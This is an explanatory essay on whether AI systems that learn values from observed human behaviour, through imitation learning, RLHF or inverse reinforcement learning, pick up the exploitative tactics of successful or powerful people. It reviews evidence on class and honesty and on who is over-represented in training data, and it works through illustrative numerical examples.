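# Whether learning values from observed human behaviour imports the strategies of the powerful

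## What is the worry about learning values from behaviour?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people care about from evidence, because nobody has managed to write a complete list. Much of that evidence is behaviour, such as what people write, choose, buy and do at work. Behaviour reflects what people want, but also what works for them in the position they hold. If the people whose behaviour makes up the record got ahead partly by taking advantage of others, a system that learns from it could pick up their tactics, or mistake those tactics for human values.

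A used-car firm might train a system to deal with customers, using years of chat logs from the ten highest earners out of a hundred traders. Those ten answer quickly and know the stock, but some of them also keep quiet about a slipping gearbox until the buyer has signed. The earnings figures don't show whether a sale came from good service or from hiding a fault, so the system learns to do both.

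Firms build systems in roughly this way. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggested replies to technical support agents, using data on 5,172 of them. The developer trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how quickly, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Access to the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents gained little. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, say this happens because the system learns in training what the most skilled agents do and passes it on to novices.

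Nothing in the study suggests that the top agents exploited anyone. Customer satisfaction held steady, and the developer also trained the system to prefer replies that show empathy. The study is good evidence that successful people's habits spread, but much weaker evidence about which habits spread in other trades. A support customer usually finds out during the chat whether the fix works, while a car buyer may discover a gearbox fault three months later, long after the firm has recorded the sale as a success.

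### Policy, reward function, strategy, value

A trader's policy is the rule for what the trader does in each situation, such as which price to open with or how to answer when a buyer asks about faults. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) formally defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The policy is the part of the trader that an observer can see. A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions, as a formal stand-in for what an agent wants.

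A strategy is a way of acting that someone chooses because it serves some further end in the circumstances. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, or would endorse on reflection. These two senses of "value" can differ. For example, a trader may love beating a colleague's sales figures but, on reflection, wish it mattered less.

Suppose one trader hides the gearbox fault because doing so brings £400 in commission, which goes towards a parent's care. This trader dislikes deceiving people and would give up £250 to avoid it, but not £400. A colleague at the next desk hides the same fault and gives honesty no weight. Their policies are identical, and a reward function of one point per pound of commission predicts both perfectly. Then the firm cuts the commission at stake to £200. The first trader starts telling buyers about the gearbox, and the second carries on as before.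 Hiding the fault was only a strategy for the first trader, whose underlying values (the parent's care and a dislike of deceit) did not change but had not shown in the logs.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of another person's weakness, need or ignorance. Hiding the gearbox fault exploits the buyer's ignorance, and tripling the price for a stranded driver exploits the driver's need. The advantage must be unfair, so a trader who knows far more about cars than the buyer but still offers a fair deal exploits nobody. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error towards a higher score, "exploitation" has the unrelated meaning of repeating actions that have already worked, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

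Research on aligning AI with human values often skips these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% figure partly reflects the sampling, since the search started from four well-known papers that train systems on human preferences and then collected work that cites them. The 79% figure depends on judgement, since the annotators agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even allowing generously for both limitations, a field that treats preferences and values as interchangeable has no ready way to describe the first trader.

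### How a system learns from people

Large language models are first trained to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the model to make the actual continuation more likely. From enough traders' logs, it learns what a trader tends to type after a buyer asks whether the car has any problems. A large body of text also contains the buyer's angry review and the consumer law the trader broke, and the model learns to continue those too. Training on prediction alone does not determine which of these kinds of text a finished product will imitate.

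Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce observed behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts a policy π to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a someone took in it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that text prediction fits this description exactly, as does supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model trains on a smaller set of exemplary answers.

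A well-known weakness of cloning is that one slip takes the system into situations no demonstrator faced, where further slips are more likely. The guaranteed limit on expected mistakes therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of one in a hundred over a twenty-step negotiation, that limit is about four mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. If the demonstrator can also show what to do in the situations the system itself gets into, the limit falls to 0.2, but the system still learns only what the demonstrator does, not why.

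Evidence about values can also come from comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the picks. The usual formula makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equal to exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. A lead of one point means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For the car firm, this changes whose behaviour counts, because the evidence is now a rater's opinion of the chat. A rater will mark down the silence about the gearbox if they know about it, but may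 well reward the chat if they see only a polite and efficient conversation.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from behaviour, but uses it to infer a reward function that would explain what people did. This requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, for instance that people always choose the best available option or that they choose better options more often. A system can then pursue the inferred reward by means that no demonstrator used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes for the inferred reward. If a developer only wants to clone the traders, it can misrepresent their motives as long as it helps reproduce their behaviour. It must be correct if the developer wants to know what people actually care about, but several reward functions usually fit the same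 behaviour.

Today's commercial models combine most of these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet material, public and private datasets and text from other models as training data. Anthropic then trains the models further to follow a written constitution, and also has workers choose between answers. Google (2026) says it trains Gemini in a similar sequence, first on web documents, code, images, audio and video, then on instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists data from users of its products. OpenAI's summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra reports private third-party datasets across many domains but does not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of this material records people at work, or who those people are.

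Explicit IRL is mostly a research method. Sun and van der Schaar use the term more broadly and count RLHF as a form of IRL, because it too infers an objective from human evidence. But the worry was originally about conduct, such as how a trader treats a buyer, and a rater's verdict on an answer is a different kind of evidence.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where the result determines the score and no human demonstration is needed. This matters when deciding whether to blame human demonstrations for a model's strategy, because a sales agent trained on profit alone could learn that staying silent is profitable without reading any traders' logs.

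### The argument in five premises

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raised an early version of the problem. If AI is to learn values from data about people, someone has to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out those who are "manifestly unethical". Gabriel concluded that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". The used-car case is harder than the one Gabriel had in mind, because the ten best earners are not manifestly unethical and the firm picked them as its models of good work.

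Spelled out, the worry rests on five premises.

1. Successful people exploit others more than the rest do.
2. Their behaviour is over-represented in the data, meaning that their share of the data exceeds their share of the population.
3. The learner cannot separate their strategies from values.
4. Pooling many people's behaviour gives the powerful more weight.
5. The system acts on what it has learned.

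Each of these can be false while the others hold. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the ten top traders hide defects, as do nine of the other ninety. If the firm trains on everyone equally, 13% of the material comes from traders who hide defects. If it counts each top trader five times, the share rises to about 21%, and if it uses only the top ten, to 40%. But if only one of the top ten hides defects, the same rate as among their colleagues, the share is 10% under all three schemes. Over-representing the successful therefore does this kind of damage only if they behave worse than others, and the amount of damage then depends heavily on how the firm weights its data.

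The premise about separating strategies from values has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) supports this version by proving that a person's policy does not split uniquely into what the person wants and how the person plans. In the weak version, the learners people actually build, using the data they actually have, tend to get the split wrong. The worry requires only the weak version, which better data or better assumptions could make false.

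A system can know how dishonest traders operate and use that knowledge to warn buyers. Conventional IRL doesn't allow for this, because the system adopts the human's reward function as its own. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) gives the example of a machine that learns from a coffee drinker that it should have a cup in the morning too. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed instead that the robot earn its reward by serving the human's reward function, which it is unsure of at first. Such a robot would fetch coffee for the drinker. This prevents the simplest kind of copying, but the robot still serves whichever human it has learned from.

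### Three possible results

People who share the worry do not always fear the same outcome, and the outcomes do not all depend on the same premises.

One worry is that the system copies exploitative tactics and treats buyers as the worst of the top traders did. This requires exploitation in the data and a system that acts on it, but no confusion about values, since a cloned policy contains no account of what the trader wanted. A better theory of human motives would therefore not help a firm that trains on the logs and deploys the result.

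Another worry is that the system misreads what the weak want. Someone may buy the car with the bad gearbox because nobody mentioned the fault, or because every other car on the lot cost too much. A learner that assumes the buyer made an informed choice from the full range will conclude that the buyer cares little about gearboxes. In the forum post *Data for IRL*, a learner makes the same error when a walker takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut, and it infers that something along the route attracts them. Gabriel adds that people with few opportunities may come to want less because they have got used to having less. The system can misread the weak even if every trader in the data is honest, because poverty and ignorance distort choices on their own.

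The remaining possibility is that the system favours the interests of the strong. Suppose one customer will pay £600 to have a car delivered on Friday instead of Monday, and another can afford at most £80 to have a gearbox repaired. A system that allots the workshop's time by adding up what customers will pay puts the Friday delivery first. It has copied nobody's tactics, and it has both figures right. The problem is that it treats what people will pay as a measure of how much their wants should count. Deleting every dishonest trader's logs would fix the first of these problems but not this one.

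## Do successful people exploit others more than the rest do?

In the used-car illustration, four of the ten top earners hid defects, compared with one in ten of their colleagues. A gap like that could reflect character, since manipulative people look for weak buyers and would do much the same in any job. It could also reflect position, the power that someone's situation gives them over others. A landlord who owns the only flats near a hospital can charge a nurse £1,300 a month for a flat worth £1,000 without being unusually greedy.

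The distinction between character and position matters because psychologists mostly test character. They put rich and poor people, or pleasant and unpleasant ones, in the same situation and compare what they do, which deliberately removes differences in position. A record of real dealings reflects both character and position. Success also means different things in different studies (wealth, rank at work, influence in a group), and a finding about one may not hold for another.

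### Are richer people less honest?

The best-known evidence that successful people exploit others more is a set of seven studies by Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In one, observers at a four-way junction near San Francisco rated 274 cars for status and noted which drivers cut in. About 12% did, and drivers of higher-status cars did so more often. In another, 35% of 152 drivers failed to give way at a pedestrian crossing, and drivers of higher-status cars were again more likely to do so. In a laboratory study, 129 students compared themselves with people at either the top or the bottom of society, and an experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar meant for children. Students who had compared themselves with the poorest, and so felt well off, took 1.17 sweets on average, compared with 0.60 for the others.

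One of the seven studies tested whether people would hide a fact that mattered to the other party. Piff and colleagues asked 108 adults to imagine hiring someone who wanted to stay at least two years, for a job that would disappear in six months. Participants rated how likely they were to tell the truth if the candidate asked about job security. The average answer was 62%, and it fell by about 4.5 percentage points for each step up a ten-rung ladder of self-rated status. People higher on the ladder also viewed greed more favourably, which statistically accounted for part of the gap. In another study, after all participants had listed three benefits of greed, lower-class participants were about as willing as upper-class participants to take bribes or overcharge customers.

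These results look weaker on inspection. In five of the seven studies, the effect of class was only about twice its standard error, which barely passes the usual significance test. If the true effects were that size, roughly half of such studies should fail the test by chance, yet all seven passed. This is a reason to want replications, though it doesn't prove that anyone left out unfavourable results.

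The replications have mostly gone badly. For *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023), Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a preregistered analysis plan. They went back to Berkeley, crossed the road 394 times and watched 683 cars at the other site, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Drivers of expensive cars behaved no worse than drivers of cheap ones in either place. In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated the greed experiment four times. Greed made a difference in three of the four and class in only one. In a *Corrigendum* (2017), the same team disclosed that the class scale in that analysis had been scored backwards, so even the one positive result is weak evidence.

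*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers in postal uniforms put wrongly addressed envelopes through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. Average wealth was about €2.5 million in the rich group and €27,000 in the poor one. Each see-through envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households sent on 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%. The figures were 77% and 28% for envelopes with cash, and 86% and 48% for those with a transfer card.

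Some of this gap in return rates between rich and poor households reflects the strain of being poor. Among poor households, the return rate fell by about eight percentage points with each week since payday, while rich households showed no such trend. An earlier version of the work, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop's *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, concluded that the two groups cared equally about others, after accounting for poverty and the need for money. The rich did not behave worse in either version, but in the published one a gap of 31 percentage points remains for transfer cards after similar adjustments.

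Broader evidence points weakly in the same direction. In *Social class and prosociality* (2025), Wu, Balliet and colleagues pooled 471 studies covering 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that higher-class people were slightly more inclined to help, share or give. The correlation was 0.065. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, someone from the upper half of society would have about a 52% chance of being in the more helpful half, where no correlation would give 50%. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, which covers 80,337 people in 76 countries, likewise finds that people with higher household incomes gave, volunteered and helped strangers more, although they trusted others less.

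The average may be close to zero because opposing effects cancel out. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, argue that working-class people tend to see themselves as connected to others, which encourages helping, while better-off people have greater means, which make helping easier. Reputation may also matter. In the pooled studies, the correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour but only 0.016 when they couldn't. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, suggests that higher-class people may care more about getting credit for generosity, but notes that only a few studies tested this. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch households thought nobody was watching.

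Helping people also doesn't rule out exploiting them. A landlord can donate to a food bank and still keep tenants' deposits on weak excuses. There is less evidence on actual wrongdoing, but Andreoni and colleagues cite a large Dutch survey in which people of higher status were no more likely to lie, steal or accept bribes.

These studies give little reason to think that rich people are worse by character, but we can learn much less from them about the effect of position. In the envelope experiment, a millionaire and a social-housing tenant had the same small chance to wrong the same stranger. In ordinary life, the millionaire is far more likely to have tenants, employees and debtors whom he or she could exploit.

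### Do manipulative people rise further?

Wealth is only a rough guide to who gets ahead, since some people inherit it. A more direct test is to measure personality before a career starts and see who ends up in charge. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, did this with groups of 457 and 214 people, who filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities and reported about 14 years later how much power they had at work. In the second group, 540 coworkers rated them too.

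Disagreeable people had gained no more power than anyone else. A person one standard deviation more disagreeable than average ended up 0.05 standard deviations higher in power in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The corresponding figures for extraversion were 0.25 and 0.24. Being disagreeable did not help even in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish.

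In the coworkers' ratings, people who intimidated others tended to have more power (a correlation of 0.21), but so did people who were generous and considerate (0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less considerate. This suggests that aggression did help them gain power in these organisations, but that being less considerate offset the benefit.

Selfish people were neither more nor less likely to be promoted than others, so this result is only partly reassuring for value learning. The study measured power, not pay, and as Anderson and colleagues point out, a well-paid lawyer may have little say in the firm. It therefore can't settle whether the ten best-paid traders are more manipulative than the other ninety. It also didn't measure how people behave once they have power. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the job may cause the bad behaviour people notice in bosses, which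 would make it exploitation by position.

Over shorter periods, intimidation can work better. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) compared dominance, which gains rank through fear, with prestige, which gains it through respect for someone's skill or knowledge. The researchers put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers and gave each group 20 minutes to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Members then rated how much they feared and admired one another.

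Dominance and prestige both worked as ways to gain influence. Ratings of dominance correlated with perceived influence at 0.68, and ratings of prestige at 0.57. The same people supplied all these ratings, which may have inflated the figures, so Cheng and colleagues also measured influence by how closely each group's final ranking matched the one each member had made privately beforehand. On that measure the correlation was a modest 0.17 for both strategies. Groups liked their prestigious members but did not particularly like their dominant ones. In the earlier research that Cheng and colleagues review, people who often rely on dominance also tend to be narcissistic (self-important) and Machiavellian (ready to manipulate others).

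Frightening people doesn't always mean exploiting them, and an exercise about the moon has low stakes. *Testing an Evo Psych theory outside of the lab* (Warren, 2019) reports that both kinds of hierarchy also appear in Cornish choirs and chess clubs, so the finding isn't confined to students who have just met. One possible reason for the contrast with the career study is that a bully at work may need the group's help for years, while a bully in a 20-minute exercise doesn't need it once the exercise ends.

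### When does exploitation pay?

A trader gains by hiding a fault when the extra earnings exceed the expected cost, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose hiding a gearbox fault brings in an extra £400. At a roadside lot where buyers never return, there might be a 10% chance of a £1,500 claim. The expected cost is £150, so the trader gains £250 on average. In a small town where buyers come back for servicing and talk to their neighbours, there might be a 65% chance of losing £1,000 in later business. The expected cost is then £650, so the trader loses £250 on average.

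Over a year, a difference of £250 per faulty car can affect who counts as successful. Suppose 100 traders each sell 20 faulty cars a year, and 13 of them hide the faults. Honest traders' earnings vary with skill and luck along a bell curve with a standard deviation of £5,000. At roadside lots, hiding faults adds £5,000 a year, so on average about four of the ten highest earners will be among the 13. In small towns, it costs £5,000 a year, so the top ten will usually include none of them. These results don't depend on whether the 13 are unusually dishonest or just work where inexperienced buyers go.

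Which case a real market is closer to depends on how likely cheating is to have consequences. That chance falls when buyers can't judge quality or courts are slow and expensive, and rises with repeat business and public reviews. Game theorists make a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cheater does better in a single round but can do worse over many.

Whether cheating helps a trader also depends on who bears the losses. If a cheated buyer tells everyone to avoid the firm, all 100 traders lose a little business, but the one who hid the fault keeps the whole commission. Dishonest traders can therefore top the firm's sales rankings even when honesty would be better for the firm as a whole.

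Repeated dealings protect people only if they can leave or warn others. Years of monthly dealings do not restrain a landlord whose tenants have nowhere else to go. Piff and colleagues suggest that people in higher-class jobs often work in greater privacy and have more money to deal with the consequences of wrongdoing. Privacy makes punishment less likely and money makes it less harmful, so these people can expect to gain more from the same wrongdoing, even if their characters are no worse. The driving studies, whose results failed to replicate, do not establish this explanation, though it could still be right.

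### For which kinds of data does the premise hold?

There is little evidence that rich or powerful people in general exploit others more than the rest do. On this evidence, a dataset that merely overrepresents their behaviour would not contain more manipulative people. Where customers can quickly see what they are getting and can go elsewhere, selecting the best performers may even favour honest ones. The technical support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied worked in fairly similar conditions.

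The premise is much more plausible for records that rank individuals by short-term earnings in trades where buyers discover faults late, such as used cars, home repairs or complicated financial products. This is an inference from incentives, since none of the studies above compares the honesty of a trade's best sellers with that of their colleagues. The size of the effect would depend on how much hiding faults raises earnings compared with ordinary differences in skill.

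Records of bargains between unequal parties, such as rent negotiations, debt collection or the hiring of people who urgently need work, can contain exploitation even when the stronger party has an ordinary character. Even if a developer screened out landlords with manipulative personalities before training a system on landlords' letters, the letter asking the nurse for £1,300 would still be in the data.

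## Whose behaviour ends up in the training data?

The second premise of the worry is that successful people are over-represented in the data. Many kinds of people leave more than their share of data, for different reasons. A landlord with 300 flats has power over hundreds of tenants, and every dealing with them can produce a letter or an email. A graduate writes easily and can be paid to judge a model's writing. Someone who posts forty comments a day may leave more text than either. An office clerk whose employer logs every click has no power but leaves a detailed record.

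The worry depends mainly on whether people who hold power over others, like the landlord, are overrepresented in the data. Education and income tend to go together, so a surplus of graduates is some evidence that well-off people are overrepresented, but it is much weaker evidence that powerful people are.

### Web text

Nobody has a census of the people who wrote the web, but audits of data origin come closest. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), by a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative, audited nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. The datasets covered 608 languages and came from organisations in 67 countries, but the balance between regions and languages had not improved significantly since 2013. Such audits can show which countries, languages and websites supply the material, but not what the writers earned or whom they employed.

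Powerful people also appear in web text more often as subjects than as authors. A property magnate may never post anything, while journalists, tenants and judges write about the magnate for years. A newspaper report on the magnate's evictions describes the tactic and usually includes somebody's opinion of it. The magnate's own memoir may describe the same tactic as good business. A model trained on both learns how evictions work and that people disagree about them. Records of the evictions without commentary would leave out that disagreement.

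Developers filter out much of the web before training, often by scoring how closely each page resembles reference material such as Wikipedia, books and news. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 over articles from American high school newspapers. Although nobody designed it to select for wealth, the filter favoured articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track whether articles were factually reliable.

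Early models trained only on web text nevertheless matched the opinions of people on low incomes better than those of the well-off. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model spreads its answers across the options exactly as the group does. The models trained only on internet data were closest to people on low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's davinci, for example, scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more.

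### People who compare answers

The results changed when OpenAI trained its models further on human examples and ratings. Santurkar and colleagues report these scores for the poorest and richest groups.

| Model | Further training on human feedback | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | no | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | yes | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | yes | 0.758 | 0.764 |
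| text-davinci-003 | yes | 0.692 | 0.708 |

This result is a shift towards the rich only in relative terms. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the match got worse for both groups, by 0.109 for the poorest and 0.069 for the richest. The final gap between them is also small. It is 0.016, about a twentieth of the distance from one answer to the next on a question with four ordered answers. A comparable model from AI21 Labs stayed closest to the poor even after training on feedback, so using raters doesn't automatically cause the shift.

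The groups closest to OpenAI's later models resembled the crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Many of those workers were young and had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues caution that they can't show the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its products. If the raters did cause it, the shift favoured educated people who needed paid online work, few of whom are likely to have been landlords with 300 flats.

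More recent models show a similar pattern outside America. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and measured how far its most frequent answer was from each person's. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, more educated people and people from the more Western countries in Europe. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in these distances as the 15 other characteristics combined, which included income, education and occupation.

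A better match doesn't necessarily mean that a group supplied more of the data. Because the method compares everyone with a single answer, a group whose members mostly agree can score higher than a more divided group with the same average view. Developers also shape models' opinions deliberately, for instance with written principles, and educated Europeans may happen to share the resulting opinions.

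Another test is how well models predict people's preferences after training on examples of those preferences. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), all six language models tested were more accurate for college-educated participants than for those without a college education. The researchers drew equal-sized samples from the groups they compared, so a shortage of less educated people in this last stage of training did not cause the gap. It could come from the models' earlier training, or from college-educated people having more predictable preferences.

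Together, these studies make a tilt towards the educated fairly likely and a tilt towards the well-off somewhat less likely. They provide very little evidence about exploitation, though, because a model can share graduates' views on climate change without having learned from them whether to tell a buyer about a faulty gearbox.

### Conversations with users

Records of chatbot use over-represent the heaviest users. If one person sends 40 messages a day and nine others send one each, the heavy user supplies 40 of the 49 messages, or 82%. That person could be a management consultant or a student. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and that using it for work was more common among educated people in highly paid professions.

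The mix of users in the training data can differ from the mix in the logs. A large company can negotiate a contract that bars the developer from training on its conversations, while an individual may never open the settings page to opt out. When that happens, the training data includes the individual's questions but not the company's negotiations, so powerful users make up a smaller share of the training data than of the logs.

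Most conversations also show what someone asked a machine to do, and only indirectly how that person treats other people. Some show this more directly, as when a landlord pastes in a tenant's email and asks for a firm reply. A developer who trains on such conversations gets the landlord's request and the reply drafted for the landlord, but rarely finds out what happened to the tenant.

### Recordings of people at work

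In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work applications and websites, and take occasional screenshots, to train its AI models. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company wanted examples of ordinary computer use, such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts, because its models were bad at these tasks.

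Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a further reason at a staff meeting in May. Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that Zuckerberg said models now learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for such tasks. Meta was thus selecting demonstrators by presumed ability. But the employees it selected had little say. They could not opt out at first, and soon after the meeting the company made layoffs affecting 8,000 jobs.

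In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and let some apply for exemptions. Then, on 22 June, it halted the whole programme. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that sensitive data, including private conversations and performance data, had been open to everyone at the company. The recording evidently captured much more than the use of drop-down menus, and such material could show how managers treat the people below them.

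The programme was still suspended in September, and by then more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that participation would be optional if the programme resumed, and that Meta has not disclosed whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. The episode is therefore good evidence of the data one large developer wanted to use, but it provides no evidence of what any finished model learned.

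Employers elsewhere mostly watch people with less power than Meta's engineers. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, describes scanners that timed warehouse workers and a clinic that tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers often test the more intrusive kinds of data collection on the workers with the least power. Employers collect these records to manage staff, and nothing in the article suggests that they train AI on them. If they did, the data would include far more of the pharmacist's behaviour than that of whoever decided to shorten the appointments. A system that imitated this behaviour would learn to work fast under orders, which is a different problem from the one this premise describes.

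### Work that professionals sell to developers

Developers also pay professionals to produce work for their models. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, cited documents and a person familiar with the project in reporting that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers doing this in late 2025, including some from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building spreadsheet models of deals such as stock market flotations and company restructurings. Applicants had to pass a chatbot interview, a test on financial statements and a modelling test. A reviewer checked each piece of work, and the banker corrected it before it went into OpenAI's systems. Roytburg adds that OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, after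 removing anything confidential.

The trade in such work is large. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said it paid about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour. That comes to roughly 23,000 hours a day, or about 2,900 people working eight hours each.

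Mercor describes its selection process in papers about the tests it builds to measure AI systems. The tests show whom the company looks for, although they are not training data. In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), experts went through an interview and a paid trial of one to two hours, and Mercor dropped under-performers along the way. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks for *APEX-Agents* (2026). Of the 42 accountants behind *APEX-Accounting* (2026), 22 had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms, and their median experience was 11 years.

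This is the clearest case of successful people supplying more than their share of the training data. However, Mercor and OpenAI select for knowledge and accuracy, which a test can measure before anyone is hired. A banker who passes a modelling test has not had to outmanoeuvre anyone, unlike a trader whose place in the top ten depends on commission. El Chmouri reports that OpenAI's bankers had to follow industry conventions on setting margin sizes and italicising percentages, which would be hard to use to exploit anyone.

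A less obvious skew comes from professionals' clients. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers work for people who can afford them. Suppose a lawyer uploads twenty letters written for landlords in disputes over deposits. The tenants mostly wrote their own replies, which the lawyer doesn't upload. The lawyer may be honest and have no power over anyone, but the data still contains twenty examples of how to argue for a landlord and none of how to argue for a tenant. Powerful people can therefore be over-represented as clients even if they never demonstrate anything themselves. There are no published figures on how common this is in the material developers buy.

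### How selection for success multiplies a skew

Developers often keep only part of what they collect. They may use records from top performers, or only the individual records that scored well on some measure. The developer of the technical support assistant partly did the former by giving top-performing agents extra weight. Both kinds of selection multiply any imbalance already in the data.

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population. Each member leaves a times as many records as anyone else, and each of those records is s times as likely to get through the filter. The group's share of the data is then

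pas / (pas + 1 − p)

The term pas stands for the group's surviving records, and 1 − p for everyone else's, measured in the same units.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 landlords own large numbers of flats, so p = 0.05. When rent is late, these large landlords always threaten eviction, and the other 950 always offer to accept instalments. Each small landlord sends one letter and each large one sends ten, so a = 10. With 500 threats and 950 offers, large landlords send 34% of the letters, nearly seven times their share of the population.

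Now suppose a property firm wants a system that gets rent paid quickly, so it keeps only the letters that brought in the money within a week. If 30% of the threats and 10% of the offers pass this filter, then s = 3. The firm is left with 150 threats and 95 offers, and the large landlords' share rises to 61%.

How often the system threatens eviction depends on how it chooses its actions. A system that picks each action as often as it occurs in the data threatens eviction 61% of the time. One that always picks the most common action threatens every late-paying tenant, although 95% of landlords never do so. A small change in the filter can reverse this second system's behaviour. It would never threaten anyone at s = 1.8 and would always do so at s = 2, because the two kinds of letter are equally common at s = 1.9.

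A tactic can also become the most common without making up a majority. If the small landlords split evenly between offering instalments, sending a reminder and phoning, each of those tactics makes up about 22% of the unfiltered records. Threats make up 34%, so they are the most common tactic even before the firm filters the records.

Real models fall between the two kinds of system. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the survey questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so for 15%. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, even where people disagreed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's, particularly after the models were trained to follow instructions. Although this evidence comes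 from survey answers rather than letters to tenants, it gives some reason to expect trained models to exaggerate whatever is most common.

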